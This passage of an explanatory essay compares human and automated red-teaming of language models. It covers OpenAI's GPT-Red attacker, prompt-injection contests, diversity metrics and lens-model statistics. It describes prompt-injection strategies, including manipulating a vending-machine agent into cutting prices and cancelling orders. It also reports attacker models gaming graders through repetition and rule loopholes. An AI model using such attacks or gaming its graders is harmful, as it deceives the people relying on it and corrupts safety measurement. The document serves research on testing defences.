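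Better feedback improves the attacks. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of criticism for a separate attacker. The attacker succeeded in 57.3 per cent of tasks when the criticism came from a critic outside the target's session, and in 63.2 per cent when it came from the session in which the attack had failed. Both attackers received written criticism, so the gap understates how much criticism from the failed session helps compared with learning only whether the attack succeeded.

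An attacker can also make its own graded score by repeating an attack and counting the successes. In one log that Wallace and colleagues published, the target had to report the first car brand in a message, and GPT-Red wrote a short program that tried five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions worked every time and one worked only once. Each reply was either right or wrong, but GPT-Red could tell from the totals which version to avoid.

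An attacker given graded feedback can raise its score without causing a real failure, because the score is only an estimate of progress. Researchers call this reward hacking. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes a test in which the attacker could choose a phrase and had to make the target print it. The score measured how probable the phrase was. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, since language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised the score but showed almost nothing about the defence. Because of reward hacking, the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

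Attacker models can also exploit loopholes in exact rules. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the target was not allowed to output emojis, symbols or pictograms, and a program checked its replies. An attacker model wrote a prompt requesting a reply in Chinese, and the program counted the Chinese reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. One of their robustness tests is a collection of these cases, so a model's score on it partly reflects quirks of the grader.

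Bonuses for apparent progress may be counterproductive. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, searched for prompt injections against GPT-4o mini, a small, older model. The basic search produced two alarms. The search with bonuses for signs of progress produced 18, none of which was a real attack. But the researchers ran this comparison with only one random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, and their other experiments showed that the seed could affect results more than the settings. The result is a reason to be wary of badly designed bonuses, but it is only weak evidence against graded feedback in general.

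### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is the fullest published example of these ideas. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and used about as much computing power for the attacker as went into the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

GPT-Red has two tools. One is a terminal, where it can write files and run code. The other sends a draft attack to the defender, the model under attack, by placing the draft where a real attacker could have put it, such as in the body of an e-mail. The defender then carries on with its task, and GPT-Red receives a record of what the defender did, often with comments from other models that act as judges. GPT-Red can revise the draft as often as its budget allows, and only the version it finally submits counts.

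This back-and-forth is useful even without special training. Wallace and colleagues used an ordinary model without safety training, not GPT-Red, when they found that a sequence of queries beat the same number of independent ones. The model's weights stayed fixed, so its advantage came entirely from seeing its earlier results. Training helps further, as GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries and also tended to make more of them. Independent attempts still have the practical advantage that they can all run at the same time.

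GPT-Red is trained through self-play, in which an attacker and defenders learn by competing. Each round starts with an ordinary task for a defender, such as searching the web or fixing a program. The training system picks where the attack will go and a goal for it, such as leaking a password. GPT-Red experiments before submitting an attack, and the defender then resumes its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does what the attack intended. The defender earns one only if it resists the attack and finishes its original task, since otherwise it could win by refusing to do anything. Both models learn from the result. In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy and rose again when the attacker found another.

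An attacker under this pressure will cheat if it can. GPT-Red is allowed to alter only one tool result or a few unimportant files, because a real attacker might control a web page but not the user's whole computer. Programs and language models check each submission against these limits, and an invalid attack gets no reward. In jailbreak tasks, judges rate how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. An attacker could cheat here by putting the harmful content into its own message and asking for a translation. OpenAI rejects such attacks, because the answer contains nothing new to the user. It also rejects messages that no real user would plausibly send. Wallace and colleagues describe the checks on prompt injections as highly effective, but they base this on reading examples and give no error rate.

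An attacker that trained against a single unchanging defender became better at beating that defender but worse at beating others. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including its most robust earlier models. After training, GPT-Red could beat nearly all of them, and in a replay of the Dziemian contest it succeeded in far more scenarios than people had. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product to sell at a loss, and cancel another customer's order.

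OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. In harder tests, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and also tested it on whole types of task left out of training. It resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of attacks across these tests. So the training carried over to unfamiliar cases, but it protected the model much less completely there than against GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

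GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the Dziemian contest, apart from one that a grader had wrongly counted as a success. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attackers had targeted other models and could not adapt to this one. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that defences with near-perfect records against fixed collections of attacks were often among the easiest to break with new ones.

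### Why attacks become alike

Rewarding an attacker only for success gives it no incentive to find a second method once one works. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI sought to fix this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They first had a language model generate a varied list of goals, each with its own test for success. They then trained an attacker to pursue the goals over several turns, with a reward for making each attack different from its earlier ones.

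The researchers multiplied the rewards, so an attack had to do reasonably well on all of them. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for novelty gets a total reward of 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 and 0.5 gets 0.30. Averaging the rewards would give the two attacks almost the same total, 0.50 and 0.55.

To measure diversity, Beutel and colleagues converted each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how much the lists differed. A score of 0 means the attacks are practically identical. They scored style separately, after removing the part of each list that reflected the attack's goal. The table gives their results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. Results for every attacker except the untrained one are averages over three trained versions. The success rates are per attempt.

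| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded only for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Varied goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, several turns, reward for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method had a success rate 17 percentage points lower, but its attacks were much more varied. A jailbreak was rewarded partly for achieving its assigned goal and partly for triggering a general filter for unsafe content, so the attackers could earn some reward without achieving the goal. They mostly did this, and the multi-turn versions achieved their assigned goals only 3 per cent of the time. The attacks varied more in wording than in what they made the target do.

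Programs can score well on diversity without producing very different attacks. Beutel and colleagues had to penalise long attacks because adding arbitrary text was an easy way to raise the diversity score. They also tested a rival method whose attacks had seemingly high diversity scores but looked much the same to a human reader.

Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that rewarding diversity slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of attack goal but raised it on unfamiliar ones. With some settings, the same reward made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why.

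Tava measured how the narrowing develops. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava compared their spread with that of the untrained attacker's attacks. In two of the three runs, the spread first grew to 141 and 166 per cent of its original level, then shrank. After 24 updates, it was at 63, 61 and 63 per cent in the three runs. Success kept rising as the spread shrank, so a team that tracked only success would have missed the narrowing. The study covers one pair of models, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results, but the three runs ended within two percentage points of each other.

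OpenAI used a population of defenders to keep its attacker's strategies varied. With only one defender, early attackers often settled on a narrow class of strategies. When the defenders had different strengths, the attacker had to find each one's weaknesses. In one early run against nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which is evidence that the attacker tailored them. The researchers base their claim that the finished GPT-Red's attacks are varied on their own reading of those attacks, and give no measure of variety comparable to Tava's.

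### Fixed goals

Even a program that generates varied attacks searches only for what its goal and score specify. If the goal is to make an agent leak a file, the program could find many ways to cause the leak but miss dangerous medical advice in the same conversation, because the advice earns no reward.

Programs can help write the goals. Beutel and colleagues gave a language model a few examples of irrelevant instructions and asked for 200 more. Their jailbreak goals came from an existing collection of requests that people had written to provoke unsafe answers. In both cases, people had decided what kind of failure to look for. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. GPT-Red also had less training on long conversations, images and jailbreaks than on other attacks, so a low success rate in those areas may reflect a weak attacker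 rather than a safe target.

### Variation between runs

Two runs of the same attacker can give different results. *AMT-X* (2026) describes a program that attacks over several turns of conversation. Its developers ran it three times with identical settings, making 42 attacks each time, and it fully succeeded in 28, 29 and 33 of them, or 67 to 79 per cent. Chance alone can explain this spread, since 42 independent attacks with a 71 per cent success rate have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. A ten-point difference between two attackers, with one run of this size each, is therefore not enough to show which is better.

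Results vary more between runs when successes are rare. Bhatt and colleagues ran two versions of their search with five random seeds each, and the number of alarms per run ranged from 0 to 16. One version averaged 4.6 alarms, but its first seed gave 16. Training also adds variation. The rival method that Beutel and colleagues tested had an average success rate of 69 per cent over three trained versions, with a reported spread of plus or minus 42 points.

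The largest test of repeatability comes from ordinary computer security. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four language models attack the same deliberately insecure server 100 times each. The models, all fairly old by 2026, broke into all three of its services in 25, 56, 61 and 85 of their runs. Claude Sonnet 4's figure of 61 is probably too low, because failures at its provider cut 39 of its runs short. The three models that ran with the same randomness setting each used between 48 and 98 distinct strategies in 100 runs, with GPT-4o mini using the most. Attacks on AI models may well be even less repeatable, because a language model is a harder target than a server with known holes and its replies vary.

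### How mechanical is an automated attacker?

Meehl defined a mechanical procedure as one that gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts. Parts of an automated attacker meet this definition, since the order of the steps, the budget and any scoring rule written in code stay the same from run to run. The program can also keep writing attacks long after a person would tire. Tava's three runs generated 110,592 attacks in training, and the only cost was computing time.

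When a language model writes the proposals, it follows no fixed formula and can respond differently to the same case. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) notes that its attackers, which used a language model to search for attacks, end with a different best attack when they start from a different seed. Turning the randomness down doesn't fully solve this. Erdem cites Anthropic's warning that its models' output can vary even at the lowest setting. These attackers therefore lack the consistency that gave simple formulas much of their advantage over experts.

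Inconsistency between runs can help a program find attacks. If one run has a 30 per cent chance of finding a particular weakness, five independent runs have an 83 per cent chance of finding it at least once. A repeatable program that missed the weakness the first time would miss it every time. However, the variation also makes risk harder to measure, because a developer has to average several runs to learn how often the program succeeds.

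Repetition also has diminishing returns, because runs of the same program tend to miss the same kinds of attack. Bhatt and colleagues found four types of attack with 20 separate searches. With 100 searches, they found many more attacks, 54 in all, but still only four types.

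## Published contests between people and programs

If repeated runs of a program keep finding the same few types of attack, a red team needs to know whether people would find others. Since 2025, several groups have published results for people and programs attacking the same or similar AI systems. None of these contests fully meets Meehl's condition that both sides work from the same evidence. One side usually had more tries, more information or a stronger reason to persist. The winner can also depend on whether one counts attempts, people or scenarios.

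### Crucible

Dreadnode, a security company, runs a free website called Crucible where anyone can practise attacking AI systems. In a typical challenge, the system holds a secret string of characters, and a user who extracts the string submits it as proof. In a challenge called popcorn, for example, a chatbot answers questions about a film database and must not reveal the contents of one hidden table. Users can type into a chat window or send messages from a program, for which Dreadnode provides sample code.

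*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Only 2 per cent of the attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49 per cent of the challenges they tried.

The main comparison counts pairs of one user and one challenge. The researchers treated a pair as automated if the user seemed to have used a program at any point. Users solved the challenge in 69.5 per cent of the 347 automated pairs and in 47.6 per cent of the pairs where they worked only by hand. Among the automated pairs, the success rate was 76.9 per cent for the 160 in which the user relied on a program throughout and 63.1 per cent for the 187 in which the user also worked by hand. The paper reports that 5.2 per cent of users employed automation, but this seems to be the share of pairs, since 347 is 5.2 per cent of the roughly 6,600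 pairs.

Neither chance nor the choice of challenges can explain a gap this large. When the manual success rate on each challenge is weighted by the number of automating users who tried it, the average is about 48 per cent, almost the same as the actual manual rate. Automated pairs also did better than manual ones on 25 of the 30 challenges, though on many of these only a handful of users automated.

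The comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from the skill and effort of the person using it, because users chose how to work. Someone who writes a program to attack a puzzle knows how to code and has decided to spend some time on it. Many other users barely tried. The median user made 18 attempts in total, and 41 per cent of users never solved anything. More than a third of users connected from Singapore, where Crucible hosted an official competition in 2024, and a competitor who sent a few messages and left counts as a failure of the manual method.

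Self-selection also affects the difference between pure and mixed automation. A user who solves a puzzle by hand in five minutes has no reason to write a program, so that success goes to the manual group. A user who gets stuck may turn to a program, and that user-puzzle pair then counts as mixed. The mixed group therefore probably contains many puzzles that the user had already failed to solve by hand, so its lower success rate is not evidence that combining the two methods works worse than using a program alone.

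The researchers also had to infer who was using a program. They split each user's activity into sessions wherever there was a gap of more than five minutes. They labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer. They used a statistical classifier to extend these labels to less obvious sessions, and two language models to judge the most likely cases of automation. GPT-4o identified 881 automated sessions, while Claude 3.7 identified only 580.

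A more serious problem is that these rules partly define automation by persistence. A person who gives up after five messages always counts as manual, and the longer a user keeps going, the more likely at least one session will look automated. Persistent users also solve more puzzles, so automation and success could be associated even if programs were no better than typing by hand.

The paper reports an average of 472.5 attempts in automated sessions and 8.0 in manual ones. The first figure cannot be right, because 868 automated sessions of that length would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total. If the manual figure is correct, automated sessions averaged at most about 72 attempts, which is still nine times as many as manual ones.

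The solving times are less reliable still. The text gives a median of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, and says that people were about 5.2 times faster, though these two medians differ by a factor of 7.7. It also gives times for two challenges that conflict with the paper's table:

| Challenge | Text: by hand | Text: automated | Table: by hand | Table: automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
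| popcorn | 167 minutes | 82 minutes | no solutions | 77.2 hours |
| whatistheflag4 | 3.9 minutes | 25.8 minutes | 321.4 hours | 0.6 hours |

The second conflict may come from comparing medians with averages. Solving time runs from a user's first attempt to the successful one, including breaks, so a few users who came back weeks later could produce an average of 321 hours alongside a median of a few minutes. This cannot explain why the text gives a manual solving time for popcorn when the table has no manual solutions. The times also exclude work on a program before the first attempt, so they do not measure effort.

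Crucible is best read as a comparison between people with and without tools, since a person chose and set up every program. Users who automated were more successful, mostly against models that were already weak by 2025 standards, such as GPT-3.5, but the results do not show how much of that success came from the programs.

### AIRTBench

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 70 Crucible challenges without human help. The models received the same descriptions and starter code that people receive, and each could write and run its own code for up to 100 steps. All but one of the models had ten runs at each challenge. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 challenges at least once and succeeded in 46.9 per cent of all its runs. This means it succeeded in about three-quarters of its runs on those 43 challenges and in none on the other 27, so a few more runs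 would probably have solved few additional challenges.

The models did best at prompt injection, with an average success rate of 49 per cent. None reached 26 per cent at breaking into surrounding software or at reconstructing a model's training data. Newer models would presumably solve more, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025.

The study ran no human group alongside the models. Dawson and colleagues compared the models with people on speed, and put the models' advantage at more than 5,000 times on hard challenges. At that ratio, a puzzle that takes a model ten minutes takes a person about 35 days. In the Crucible data, people who succeeded by hand on the challenge with the lowest success rate per attempt took 1,493 hours on average, or about two months. These times almost certainly include nights, jobs and weeks of doing something else, because nobody works on a puzzle that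 long without a break. Elapsed time may matter to a company waiting for test results, but the ratio is a poor measure of how much work either side did.

### Twenty-nine shared scenarios

*The Attacker Moves Second* reports the closest thing to a direct contest between people and a program. The researchers held an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections, for example to make an agent add an outsider to a company's chat. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but did not know which model they were attacking or whether a defence protected it. The researchers also ran their evolutionary search in 29 scenarios.

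In each of the 29 scenarios, at least one person succeeded. The search program succeeded in 69 per cent of them, using up to 800 queries for each. Only three people tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the program did.

The gap between the best person and the program was about two scenarios, which is too small to show that either was better. The scenarios also overlap, because the researchers reused tasks with different models and defences. For each of the five defences with detailed human results, they tested a single task on six model configurations. The 29 scenarios therefore provide less evidence than 29 independent ones would.

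The gap between the crowd and the program is much larger, but it compares up to several hundred people with one run of the program. The researchers say that the search varies a lot between runs and would probably benefit from restarts. If every run had an independent 69 per cent chance in every scenario, two runs should break about 90 per cent of scenarios and four runs about 99 per cent. If the program always failed in the same scenarios, more runs would add nothing. The true figure probably lies between these extremes. Longer runs would have helped less, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

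The paper also reports that people needed fewer queries than the program, with the best participant using as few as 50. But it counts a human success if any participant succeeded within a given number of queries. This limit appears to apply to each participant separately, so 200 people with 50 queries each could make 10,000 queries between them, compared with the program's 800.

The contest's rules put people at a disadvantage in other ways. Participants had to meet a stricter rule, that the agent must also finish its user's task. The researchers ignore this rule in the main results, but participants still had to aim for it. They also lost points for long attacks, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200, so someone who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, many of which would fail.

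Participants also spread their effort unevenly, which makes their success rates per submission hard to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8 per cent of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7 per cent succeeded against a defence that marks off trusted text. Skilled participants, or people who had already found a working idea, probably made a larger share of the submissions against the defence. This explanation is more likely than the defence having made the model easier to attack.

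### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Dziemian and colleagues describe a much larger contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model.

No program took part, because the organisers wanted to compare models, not attackers. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a blog post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that they used people because real attackers keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to their target, so a test has to keep changing too. OpenAI later used the Arena as the human side of a comparison.

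Participants could try an attack, read the reply and try again before asking the judges for a verdict. The 8,648 successes were 3.2 per cent of attempts but 12.8 per cent of the roughly 68,000 submissions for judging. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest failure rate per attempt and failed at least once in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds.

Most attacks also had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's reply had hidden this from the user and met any other conditions. For Claude Opus 4.5, fewer than a quarter of the attacks that passed the first test also passed the second, so counting only harmful actions would have given a success rate about four times as high.

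Averages per participant mean little in a contest like this, because the 50 most active people made about 88 per cent of the attempts. They made roughly 4,800 each, while the other 414 made about 80 each. The most active people also account for about 88 per cent of the successes. If the same 50 people led both counts, they did well mainly by trying more often, since their success rate per attempt would have been about the same as everyone else's. A few individuals still stood out. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and in four of the groups a single person had contributed every attack.

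### GPT-Red on a copy of the Arena

OpenAI ran its attacker model on an internal copy of the Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red reports success "on 84% of scenarios compared to 13% for humans". No other published contest between people and a program is as lopsided.

People probably broke GPT-5.1 in a larger share of scenarios than the human figure of 13 per cent might suggest. Dziemian and colleagues collected successful attacks from the Arena, with at most nine per model in each scenario. Their collection has 109 attacks on GPT-5.1, which must come from at least 13 scenarios. The main rounds had 37 scenarios, so people broke GPT-5.1 in at least 35 per cent of them. The true share is probably higher, because GPT-5.1 joined only for the second main round and so faced fewer scenarios.

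Wallace and colleagues give an "average" attack success rate in the GPT-Red paper but do not explain how they calculated it for people. They say they took the contest's scenarios, removed the attack a person had written and had GPT-5.5 or GPT-Red write a new one. The 13 per cent may therefore be the share of individual human attacks that worked on GPT-5.1, which would average over strong and weak participants and perhaps include attacks written for other models. The 84 per cent is the success rate of attacks that GPT-Red submitted after testing and revising them.

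Another result fits this reading. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack for each scenario and could not query the target. People with days to retry should break far more scenarios than one such attempt per scenario would, but their average attack might well do no better.

The two sides also had different information. People could read the whole conversation before attacking, whereas GPT-Red typically sees only the user's latest message and the text it will replace. But the feedback on GPT-Red's test attacks often includes the probabilities the target gave to its words, which the Arena's participants did not have. These probabilities can show that an attack is getting closer to working.

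GPT-Red also had more practice. Its training opponents may have included GPT-5.1, although the Arena's scenarios were new to GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 appeared to people under a false name among a dozen other targets, and they made fewer attempts on it than on the others. If OpenAI's copy left out the Arena's second test and checked only whether the agent took the harmful action, GPT-Red also had a much easier task than the people did.

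The gap between 13 and 84 per cent comes partly from repeated queries to the target and partly from training. GPT-5.5 improved substantially once it could query GPT-5.1 and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still. The gap also depends on the target, since GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4 per cent in the same kind of exercise.

The published figures show that a program can find a working attack against GPT-5.1 in most of these scenarios without a person writing the attacks. They do not establish whether GPT-Red broke more scenarios than the whole crowd, because the crowd's share could be anywhere from 35 per cent upwards. Wallace and colleagues do not conclude that GPT-Red is generally better than people. The organisers chose every scenario and goal in advance, so the Arena could not fully test whether people find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

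### A pooled test from September 2026

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence against prompt injection with both human experts and automated attackers. The defence turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, because models are less likely to obey instructions in an image. Seven experts spent a total of 144 hours attacking four models on banking tasks, at a cost of about $20,000. They could see the models' replies and actions. Two automated attackers worked on banking tasks and some others. One used reinforcement learning to write short additions to a fixed template, and the other had a language model rewrite the whole attack after each failure.

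For their main results, Zhang and colleagues replayed every attack that either the people or the programs had found, and counted a task as broken if any of them worked. The defence cut the share of tasks broken from 83.3 to 31.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini and from 97.6 to 9.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Pooling the results of people and programs suits a test of a defence, because a hole is dangerous whether a person or a program finds it. But the combined rate cannot show whether the $20,000 for human experts was well spent. To judge that, a red team would need to know how many tasks only the people broke and how many only the programs broke.

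### How the count decides the winner

The published results support opposite conclusions, depending on what one counts:

| What one counts | Comparison | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the crowd | 100% against 69% of 29 scenarios | People |
| The best individual | 75% against 69% of 29 scenarios | People, by about two scenarios |
| The other two people who tried everything | Both below 69% of 29 scenarios | Program |
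| Probably the average human attack | 13% against 84% on the Arena copy | Program |
| Equal total queries | No published result | Unknown |
| Equal cost | No published result | Unknown |

Like repeated tries, the crowd has an advantage because only one attempt needs to succeed. If each of 200 participants has an independent 2 per cent chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98 per cent. One run of a program with a 69 per cent chance would be less likely to succeed than the crowd, though about 35 times as likely as any one participant. Comparing 200 people with 200 runs would be fairer, but that may not matter to a developer who can invite 200 people cheaply.

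A company hiring one tester would need results for people with similar experience who had worked through the same scenarios. Only three people in the 29-scenario contest worked through every scenario, and all three chose to do so. The best result among several hundred participants is a poor guide to how the next hire will perform, partly because some of it is luck. An average that includes people who sent three messages and left is also a poor guide.

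Giving people and programs the same number of queries favours people, who can spend ten minutes thinking before each one. Programs can make hundreds of queries in that time, so they have the advantage when both sides get equal time instead. *The Attacker Moves Second* acknowledges this problem and warns against judging either side by the number of attempts before its first success.

The cost of finding a successful attack depends on which expenses are included. The Arena's prizes came to less than $5 for each successful attack, but most of the labour was unpaid. The experts in the study by Zhang and colleagues cost about $139 an hour. If each Arena attempt took one minute, paying for the time at that rate would have cost about $630,000, or $73 for each success. The cost of a program likewise depends on whether training is included. GPT-Red may be cheap to run on one more scenario because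 OpenAI has already paid for its training, but a company without its own attacker would have to pay to train one.

### What an equal-terms trial would hold fixed

Chouldechova and colleagues ask when attack success rates can measure a system's safety and when they can measure an attack's strength. A trial comparing people with programs has to measure the strength of the attackers, so everything else should stay the same. Both sides would attack the same version of the target, with the same settings and safeguards, in scenarios new to both.

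*GreyZone* (2026) tested four automated red-teaming services but no people. The researchers ran each service three times on each of 46 scenarios in ten applications, for a total of 552 runs. Each service had up to ten turns when it attacked through the chat and a single injection when it planted text elsewhere. The researchers used the same check of the application's final state to decide whether an attack had succeeded, and they recorded the time and tokens each service used.

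Adding people would require further rules. The organisers would assign people at random to work by hand or with a program, to avoid Crucible's self-selection. Everyone would spend the same time on every scenario, so that nobody could skip the hard ones, and the order would vary, so that practice would not favour the last ones. The organisers would pay for each scenario broken, because a prize for short attacks rewards a different skill.

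Both sides would also need the same information, so if the program receives the target's word probabilities, people should be able to see them too. The grader should not know who wrote an attack, and should run each final attack several times. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model each had originally broken, many failed.

No single budget is fair to both sides, so the trial should report how success grows with queries, hours and money. Wallace and colleagues similarly plotted the successes of two programs, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red, on ten data-theft tasks against the tokens each used. GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy tasks, so a comparison that stopped early would have shown no difference. GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to succeed on harder tasks.

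Such a trial need not be expensive. Giving seven experts half an hour on each of *GreyZone*'s 46 scenarios would take 161 hours and cost about $22,000 at the rate Zhang and colleagues paid. A trial with 46 scenarios could easily detect a gap as large as 84 against 13 per cent. Reliably detecting a gap of 75 against 69 per cent would take about 870 scenarios per side if the two sides attacked separate samples, or fewer if they attacked the same ones.

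## Reasoning about combinations of cues

Even a trial on equal terms would not show why one side breaks more scenarios. One common explanation for people's successes is that experts see how the parts of a situation fit together. Psychologists call this configural reasoning, in which the meaning of one cue depends on the others. A weighted sum of cues cannot capture this, because each cue adds the same amount regardless of the others.

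Suppose a tester disguises a prompt injection as an invoice or as a calendar entry, and the assistant that reads it is either paying bills or arranging meetings. With invented success rates, the results might look like this:

| Disguise | Assistant is paying bills | Assistant is arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 20% | 0% |
| Calendar entry | 0% | 20% |

Each disguise succeeds 10 per cent of the time on average, and so do attacks on each task. A weighted sum of disguise and task therefore predicts 10 per cent for all four combinations, which is wrong in every case. A person who asks whether the disguise suits the task predicts them correctly. A formula could too, but only if someone first thought to include "disguise suits task" as a separate cue.

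### Tests of experts' pattern reading

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that produces a profile of scores, seemed a good test of configural reasoning because many clinicians believed they had to read the profile as a whole. In Goldberg's 1965 study, clinicians used 861 of these profiles to distinguish psychosis from neurosis. They were right 62 per cent of the time on average, and the best clinician was right 67 per cent of the time. A formula that only added some scores and subtracted others was right 70 per cent of the time. The comparison does not show how the clinicians reached their judgments. They may have seen real patterns but applied them inconsistently, or relied on patterns that did not exist.

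Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer (1968) gave radiologists descriptions of stomach ulcers that systematically combined a few yes-or-no signs, and asked how likely each ulcer was to be malignant. This let them split the variation in each radiologist's ratings into parts due to single signs and parts due to combinations. Even for the radiologist who relied most on combinations, the largest combination effect accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation.

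Figures of this kind understate how common pattern reading is. Suppose a radiologist gives a high rating only when two particular signs appear together, and each sign appears in half of the cases, independently of the other. A weighted sum of the two signs still accounts for two-thirds of the variation in the ratings, leaving one-third for the combination. But 3 per cent is far below one-third, so none of these radiologists can have relied mainly on a rule about one pair of signs.

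### Why adding works where cues interact

The same arithmetic explains why a linear rule can predict well even when the effects of cues are not additive. Suppose an attack succeeds 20 per cent of the time when two conditions both hold and never succeeds otherwise. If each condition holds in half of the cases, independently, the best weighted sum predicts 15 per cent when both hold, 5 per cent when one does and −5 per cent when neither does. These figures are wrong, and a negative rate is impossible, but the sum still ranks the right combination first, and its predictions correlate 0.82 with the true rates. If the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the correlation between predictions and true rates rises to 0.89.

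The sum works well here because each condition either helps or makes no difference. In the invoice example, each disguise helps with one task and hurts with the other, so the sum is useless. Kuncel and colleagues had not found this kind of reversal in research on hiring.

Even patterns of two or three cues are hard to learn from data. Ten cues form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so a researcher with a few hundred past cases may predict better by leaving real patterns out.

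### How much insight an expert needs

In the lens model, the term C captures any valid insight beyond a weighted sum. The expert in the earlier example (match of weights G = 0.95, predictability of the task Re = 0.7, consistency Rs = 0.8) needed a C of about 0.31 to match the linear model of that expert. This break-even value comes from setting their two accuracies equal and solving for C:

C = [G·Re / √(1 − Re²)] · √[(1 − Rs) / (1 + Rs)] ≈ 0.93 × 0.33 ≈ 0.31.

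The value changes a great deal with the task and the expert. These examples all keep G at 0.95:

| Case | Re | Rs | C needed to match the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| More consistent expert | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| More predictable task | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Less predictable task | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.10 |

An expert's insight most easily improves predictions where weighted sums predict badly. In the invoice example, Re is zero, so any valid insight predicts better than the linear model.

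An expert can reach a C of 0.31 only if the outcomes contain real patterns that the weighted sum misses. In the earlier example, the best weighted sum leaves 51 per cent of the variation in outcomes unexplained. If half of the unexplained variation in the expert's judgments is random error and the other half tracks the real patterns perfectly, those patterns have to account for about a fifth of what the sum leaves unexplained, or 10 per cent of all the variation in outcomes. No expert can reach break-even if the variation the sum leaves unexplained is mostly chance.

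Published studies suggest that most judges fall short of it. Kaufmann and Wittmann found an average gain of 0.07 from replacing judges with models, and a gain of 0.03 when the judges were experts. If the other values were those of the example, these gains would correspond to a C of about 0.15 for judges overall and about 0.24 for experts. Real values vary from task to task, so these conversions are only illustrations. They are consistent with some experts beating their models by seeing more than a weighted sum can express.

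Some judges did beat their models, though not always because of expertise. In the study where clinicians estimated IQ from inkblot tests, the clinicians beat their models by up to 0.17, but five students beat theirs by 0.19. The study's fitted formulas were also unstable because it used only 30 profiles with ten cues each. For personality profiles, Kaufmann and Wittmann calculate that models of 29 clinicians did better than the clinicians by 0.02 on one set of 77 profiles and worse by 0.05 on another set of 181.

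A high C does not prove pattern reading either. A doctor who notices that a patient looks frightened will have a positive C if the formula has no cue for fear, even if the doctor only adds this fact to the others. Similarly, Rs is low both for an expert who judges erratically and for one who follows a complicated rule perfectly, because a linear model cannot reproduce either. Researchers can distinguish the two by showing the expert some cases twice.

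An expert who claims to read patterns in cues needs a record of predictions more accurate than those of a linear model given the same cues. A convincing explanation of one case is not enough, since people can describe a pattern after learning the outcome. A red team could collect such a record by asking testers to predict which attacks will work before anyone runs them.

### Attacks that fit their targets

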